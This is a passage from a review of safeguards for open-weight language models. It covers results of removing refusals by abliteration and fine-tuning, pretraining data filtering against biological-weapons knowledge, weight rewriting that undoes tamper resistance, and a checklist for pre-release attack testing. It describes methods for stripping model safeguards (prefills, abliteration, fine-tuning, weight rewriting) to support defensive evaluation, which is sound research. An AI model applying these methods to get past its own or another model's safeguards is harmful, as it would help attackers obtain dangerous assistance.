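| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +5 points | −26 points |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +37 points | −3 points |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | −1 point | −1 point |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +17 points | +14 points |

OLMo fits the ARA developer's account well, since the newer model resisted the standard methods but not ARA. The larger Qwen pair does not fit that account. The newer Qwen also refused 13 points more than the older one before any edit, which is enough to explain its rise under the direction-based methods. Gemma's small rise under those methods came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma kept fewer refusals than the older one.

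Much of the rest could be due to chance, since Young ran each search only once on the larger models. On the smallest pair, a second run changed the share of refusals by a median of 9 points and erased ARA's 14-point difference. Only the OLMo rise stood out from this variation under both of Young's methods of estimating it. Nobody has checked the judge against human ratings of edited models.

The study also understates what a determined attacker can do. Other people had published edited versions of the newer Qwen and OLMo models that refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the requests, compared with 14.0% and 10.8% for Young's best versions. The average scores of these other versions on five tests of ability stayed within a point of the originals. If an edited model still refuses many requests, it may therefore be only because the search stopped too early.

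### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training hides knowledge that the model still has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from acquiring it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without documents related to biological weapons.

The filter first checked each document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. The strictest version removed any document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. In a more selective version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put back the ones it classified as safe. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

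This approach doesn't depend on refusal. In simplified terms, an attacker gets useful help with probability

$$P(\text{useful}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{model complies})$$

A prefill or abliteration makes a model more likely to comply, while filtering its training data makes its answers less likely to be right. Suppose an attacker gets the model to comply 90% of the time. If 80% of those answers are right, 72% of attempts succeed, but if filtering lowers that share to 10%, only 9% do. A normal attack success rate could miss this improvement completely, because a judge that looks for compliance may count a confident wrong answer as a success.

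The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous subjects, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. The questions came from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, so the results don't directly measure how much a filtered model would help someone build a weapon.

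When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts in filtered models' prompts, as a search tool might, the models could still use them. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. But no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can remove virology papers from the training data, but can't filter out the ability to write a convincing fraudulent email, because writing an honest one takes the same skills. Developers have to filter before training, so filtering can't help with models that are already public.

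**Disputes about durability.** Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the resistance to fine-tuning may be partly an illusion. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, but some of them learn faster than others. An attacker can cheaply rewrite the weights into a faster set before training starts. The researchers tried this on O'Brien and colleagues' models, fine-tuning each one on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps:

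| Model | Correct on questions used in training | Correct on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting closed the gap completely on the training questions and mostly on the others. It also made a model trained on unfiltered data look about as resistant as one trained on filtered data. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. Three runs of 293 steps are too few and too short to establish that, given that the original study went to 10,000 steps. But the experiment does show that slow relearning doesn't prove a model lacked the knowledge.

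In theory, a model that contains no information about a harmful task can still learn it in one training step, because the attacker's training data can supply the information. A model's lack of knowledge at release therefore doesn't determine how fast it will learn. Filtering the original training data still helps against someone who only prefills or abliterates the model, since neither method adds knowledge.

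Other recent work is more favorable. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by training a model to be worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while it learned everything else. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, although this trade-off improved with model size. Since *DETER* also measures how slowly a model relearns, its method should be evaluated with Rosati and colleagues' test too.

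Developers already filter the training data of specialized biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. The paper also cites work by Rathi and Radford, who found that filtering out a subject reduced performance on it more in larger language models than in smaller ones. This is encouraging, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

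### What to test before release

Tests before release have to cover what users could do with the weights afterward. Casper and colleagues list realistic testing of this kind as an open problem for open-weight models, so there is no settled procedure, but the failures so far suggest a reasonable minimum for these tests.

The first step is to test the model with every control a local user has. These include several kinds of short and long prefill in both the reasoning and the answer, skipped reasoning, varied sampling and restrictive formats. Testers also need to compare each attack with the same number of ordinary attempts, since repetition alone can produce harmful replies.

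The developer should then attack the weights with fine-tuning, more than one kind of abliteration, and combinations of these with prefills. A defense can pass one of these tests and fail another, as Kuo and colleagues' results show. A defense claimed to resist fine-tuning should also withstand Rosati and colleagues' rewriting of the weights. Young's results are a reason to repeat each search and include the best edits others have published for similar models.

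A low rate of harmful output is evidence for a defense only if the model still works. Brugere and colleagues' measures of coherence, directness and unnecessary refusals help identify defenses that reduce harm only by breaking the model. Prefill tests can also mislead, because a model that recognizes inserted text may behave better than it otherwise would. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, which began with earlier messages that showed misbehavior, Opus 4.5 disowned those messages 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using realistic prefills and reporting detection and resistance separately.

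If an attack fails on all $n$ independent requests, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. An attack that fails on all 100 requests in a test could therefore still succeed about 3% of the time, which is a lot for a model that people download millions of times.

The most informative test may be to remove the refusals first and see what the model can do. Removing them can make a model much more compliant without making it much more capable. Young cites a study in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. A developer can give the edited model the documents and tools an attacker would have, and ask specialists to check whether its answers would work. The loss of refusals matters much less if the answers wouldn't work, but if they would, the developer should assume that someone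 will get them after release.
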